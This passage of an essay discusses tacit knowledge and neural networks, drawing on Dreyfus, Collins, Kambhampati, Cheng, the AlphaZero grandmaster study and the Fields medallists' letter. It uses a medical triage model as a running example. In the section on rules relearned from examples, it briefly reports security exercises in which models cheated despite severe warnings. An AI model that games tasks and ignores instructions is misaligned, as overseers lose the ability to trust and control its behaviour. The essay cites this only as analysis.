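For evidence of causal systematicity, Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues with GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a small part of the network so that it associated the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The change usually carried over to paraphrases without affecting unrelated facts, as it should if a shared mechanism produces the answers. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over, and others affected unrelated facts. A later study also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng's method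 may not have found where the fact was stored.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that the model had only memorized sentences, but it involved a fact anyone can state, the location of the Eiffel Tower. A closer test of an expert's unspoken skill would be to find whatever in a medical model responds to sudden confusion, alter it, and see whether the model's advice changes for every patient who became confused overnight.

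### Many networks fit the same examples

The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles the last, or with 7, if one adds 1, then 2, then 3. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out in 1992 that such puzzles have more than one possible answer, and that test-takers do well because most people share a sense of which one is reasonable. A network that gives a different answer has also generalized, but from a different pattern in the examples.

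They thought this was a serious obstacle because a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them. Two networks that started with different weights could give the same answers on every training case and completely different answers on new ones.

Suppose that in every message our doctor marked "today", the confusion was sudden and the patient was over 70, while in every message she marked "can wait", the confusion was long-standing and the patient was younger. One network learns to rely on suddenness and another on age, and both reproduce all her verdicts. Then a woman writes that her 45-year-old husband has been confused since this morning. The first network marks her message "today", and the second marks it "can wait".

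Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story they call a legend. The army trained an early network to detect tanks partly hidden among trees, using photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network also did well on photographs the researchers had held back from training, but it failed completely on a new set taken in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

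They concluded that a network would share people's sense of similarity only if it shared the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialization. They thought human experts mostly agree, even though each has seen different cases, because students first learn the same concepts and rules, which leaves their brains in a similar state before they start learning mainly from experience. In their view, a network would need some equivalent of that early teaching.

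Researchers have documented real failures similar to the one in the legend. Budding describes an image model that recognized horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its training set. Nobody noticed at first, because the test pictures came from the same collection. A dermatologist would not mistake surgical ink on the skin for a symptom, but according to a column in Communications of the ACM, such markings next to harmless moles easily misled an approved commercial system for detecting melanoma.

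These cases show that a network can rely on a cue no person would use, but not that networks generalize in arbitrarily different ways. Some evidence suggests that large ones don't. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one model learned from images and another from text. Researchers can test this by checking whether close neighbors in one model's representations are also neighbors in the other's. Budding also cites studies in which language models' representations reflected human knowledge, such as which colors resemble each other.

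This counts only partly against the 1992 prediction. In Huh's comparison of language and image models, the overlap between neighbors reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Models can also converge on a mistake. Two networks trained on the tank photographs might both learn about the weather, and their agreement would make the error look like a real finding. A developer who wants to know whether a medical model has learned what the doctor knows should test it on patients from another hospital rather than treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

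### How far text can replace socialization

A language model learns from far more of human life than any network could in 1992. People's writing records what they consider urgent, rude, funny or irrelevant. It includes many accounts of strokes and many jokes about lost keys, and a model trained on it can learn that a description of a father confused since yesterday is more like the accounts of strokes. Demonstrations and ratings then add something like a teacher's corrections. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a similar view, as an alternative to the usual debate about whether these models are intelligent agents.

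The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years among physicists studying gravitational waves, describes more precisely what text leaves out. He classifies tacit knowledge by why people don't state it.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because nobody has yet had the occasion or the understanding to state it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to matter, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing why.

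Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge is the kind a cyclist has. Collins thinks science could explain it fully, even though no rider could use the explanation fast enough to stay upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group and changes with it. A soldier can repeat the same salute every time, but a greeting has to suit the occasion, and the wrong one may seem like a joke or an insult. Collins expects machines to manage bodily skills more easily than collective ones, because keeping up with a group's habits requires taking part in its life.

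This distinction has not always led to good predictions. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) recounts Collins's argument that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because driving depends on social knowledge. Self-driving cars now do this. Either driving takes less social knowledge than Collins thought, or machines can learn more of it from examples.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, now accepts that neural networks can potentially keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but objects that they have no moral compass and present fabrications as fluently as facts. Collins and Thorne add that networks have succeeded because they come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society, but that they still lack the conversation of small groups of experts, where new knowledge begins.

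Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to specialists and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper came from a university professor and looked professional, but the specialists chose to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, its citations stayed within a small circle, and the style was subtly wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking to one another.

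A model could now check several of these reasons in written records, including the author's publications and the journal's citations. The argument is stronger for judgments that nobody has written down yet. Suppose doctors at several hospitals have begun telling each other that a new guideline on confusion leads them to send too many patients home. A published correction may be a year away, and until then a model that learns only from text will treat the guideline as sound.

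Collins and Thorne accept that developers could let a model listen to experts. But groups of experts control who takes part in their conversations, and a model that listened to everyone would also learn from cranks. Collins and Thorne think the model would need a structured apprenticeship, first in physics as a whole and then in the specialty.

Collins and Thorne also make the bolder claim that models appear to get cleverer because people have written more or corrected the models by hand, not because the models reason better. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, but about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne then invented a new variant, on which models' answers differed starkly from people's, and predicted that models would soon match people on it too.

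This claim is hard to test with puzzles that people discuss online, because Collins and Thorne can attribute any improvement to the discussion. A problem with no written solution is a fairer test. Models were solving major open problems in mathematics by September 2026, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. It is therefore no longer tenable to say, as Collins and Thorne did earlier that year, that models can manage a doctoral student's literature search but not the original thinking. They do accept that machines could contribute to sciences where everyone agrees on the procedures, and they might count mathematics as one of these. Their point about conversation still holds, because a model that reasons very well can still lack information about what experts have stopped believing.

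### Rules relearned from examples

Learning from examples makes sense for a skill that nobody can put into words. In 2021, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained that AI researchers had begun to use this approach for all knowledge, including knowledge that people had already written down. He called this "Polanyi's revenge". He accepted that learning was the right approach for recognizing faces, but his concern was whether people can understand and correct what a machine has learned.

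He cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He also heard that companies were converting their standard procedures into training data so that a model could learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and instead tries to work them out by watching colleagues. She might discover how the company really operates, but it would take her a very long time.

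Converting rules into examples also makes knowledge harder to inspect. Suppose a hospital has a written rule that anyone with new confusion must be seen the same day. An engineer could put the rule into an expert system, and a doctor could read it, challenge it, or add an exception. If the hospital instead trains a network on 10,000 past decisions made under the rule, nobody can find the rule in the weights. When the hospital changes the rule, the old decisions become wrong examples. The network may also have learned from the occasions when staff broke the rule. Kambhampati argues that many worries about bias, reliability and people's ability to contest a machine's decisions come from this preference for examples.

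His evidence about industry was anecdotal, and language models have since weakened the complaint. A hospital can now write its rule in plain English in a model's instructions, and developers train models on written rubrics. But models don't always follow instructions. In the security exercises where models cheated, even the most severe warnings did not end the cheating. An engineer still has to test a model on many cases to find out whether it will follow the hospital's rule.

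Editing a network directly, as Meng's team did, might one day make corrections easier. For now, an engineer who changes one fact has to check that the model applies the change everywhere it should and nowhere else. Changing a line in an expert system could also have unexpected effects, but anyone could read the line.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

People might still learn from a machine that cannot explain itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself.

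The researchers first searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, which they defined as units of knowledge useful for a task. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and they assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They looked for directions associated with AlphaZero's plans over several moves. They kept a concept only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

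The researchers then turned the concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top players. Each player tried puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages the study reports.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
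|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the natural square. In one line of play, that small weakness justified giving up the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why it worked. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves for the concept before, but found two of four on new puzzles.

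The result is encouraging but weak. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's calculations. Some of the gain could come from players learning what sort of move AlphaZero tends to choose. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. When the concept was giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed one afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, perhaps because it went against what they had long practiced.

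If the players did learn, they learned from cases, as Polanyi's medical students did, but with a machine as the teacher. That would suggest knowledge can pass from a network to a person without anyone putting it fully into words, at least when the person is already an expert. This would be harder in medicine, because a doctor could not check a surprising recommendation as a player can, by playing out the next ten moves.

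### Whether such knowledge can be written down

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that language models cannot be completely explained. Cheng assumes that machines can acquire unstated skills and asks whether people could ever write those skills down. If a set of readable rules fully described what a language model does, it would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist, and whatever makes language models better must lie in what rules cannot capture.

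The weak step in the argument is the comparison with expert systems. The systems people built in the 1980s were weaker than today's models, but that doesn't mean every possible set of rules would be. If someone found a set of rules that fully explained a model, it would by definition be an expert system as good as the model. Even if no such set exists, it doesn't follow that everything valuable lies in the unexplained part, because people might explain many useful abilities separately.

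Cheng also offers a reason why experts cannot write down their skill, using the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the cut, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng concludes that separate if-then rules fail because they cannot represent how the conditions continuously influence one another, not because there are too many conditions.

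This explains well why an apprentice can't learn carving from a list, but it goes too far as a claim about what anyone could ever write. Physicists routinely write equations for quantities that continuously affect one another, such as the motions of planets, and Polanyi's formula for the cyclist's curves is a small example. Cheng himself thinks research into networks' inner workings is valuable for reducing dangerous blind spots, even if it never yields a complete explanation. A hospital would benefit from even a partial explanation if it showed that a model was relying on ink marks.

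Polanyi scholars disagree about whether building a machine that performs a skill makes the skill explicit. Collins, as Lowney explains, thinks it does, since engineers can in principle say how the parts produce the result. Lowney thinks this is a mistake. A physicist could describe every particle in a steam engine and still not know whether the engine was working or broken, because "broken" makes sense only in terms of what the engine is for. Likewise, a doctor couldn't work out from a complete record of a network's arithmetic what the network had detected about a patient.

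Lowney has the stronger case if "explicit" means that a person can grasp and use the explanation, while Collins is right if it means only that every step is on record. The record is still useful in practice, because researchers can stop a network at any point, change a number and run it again, which they cannot do with a doctor's brain.

In a second paper, *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) calls the success of neural networks a strong validation of Polanyi, because they combine many small clues into a whole much as he thought people do. But Lowney holds that machines do not "dwell in" the clues as living beings do, since they have no experience of what the clues mean. This claim about consciousness bears on whether a machine knows anything in the full human sense, but testing the machine's advice to the worried son could not settle it.

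### Solving and understanding

A mathematical proof is as explicit as knowledge can be, yet people can have a proof without feeling they understand why the theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, accept that language models can now solve major open problems. They object to AI companies treating such problems as benchmarks, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

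In psychologists' terms, their argument is that the solution of a famous problem used to be a reliable cue that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem becomes a weaker cue that human understanding has grown. Tao and colleagues also fear that the rush to announce results will leave too little time to isolate the new methods and credit earlier work.

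Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematics faces a crisis, but he disagrees that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He thinks the field has benefited from having both mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems and mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand.

Gowers's group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by first working out how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without that understanding. Gowers admits that this removed one of the main motivations for the work, but he still thinks it is worth finding out how people find proofs.

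Proofs and Prompts published two replies to the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and the proof classifying the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for decades by counting their papers.

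Nguyen's point is a good defense of using a machine's proof before anyone understands it, because a proof checker can confirm every step, but medicine has no such checker. If a model's assessment is that the father can wait until Monday, a doctor who understands why sudden confusion is dangerous can object before anyone is harmed. Without her, the hospital may discover the mistake only after patients are harmed.

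Tao and colleagues also warn that years of training used to produce both answers and people who could ask new questions. Hospitals could have the same problem. If a model decides which callers need same-day care, junior doctors will make fewer of these decisions and find out less often that they were wrong. The hospital may then have fewer doctors who can spot the model's mistakes, and the model's developers may find fewer experts whose judgment is worth buying.
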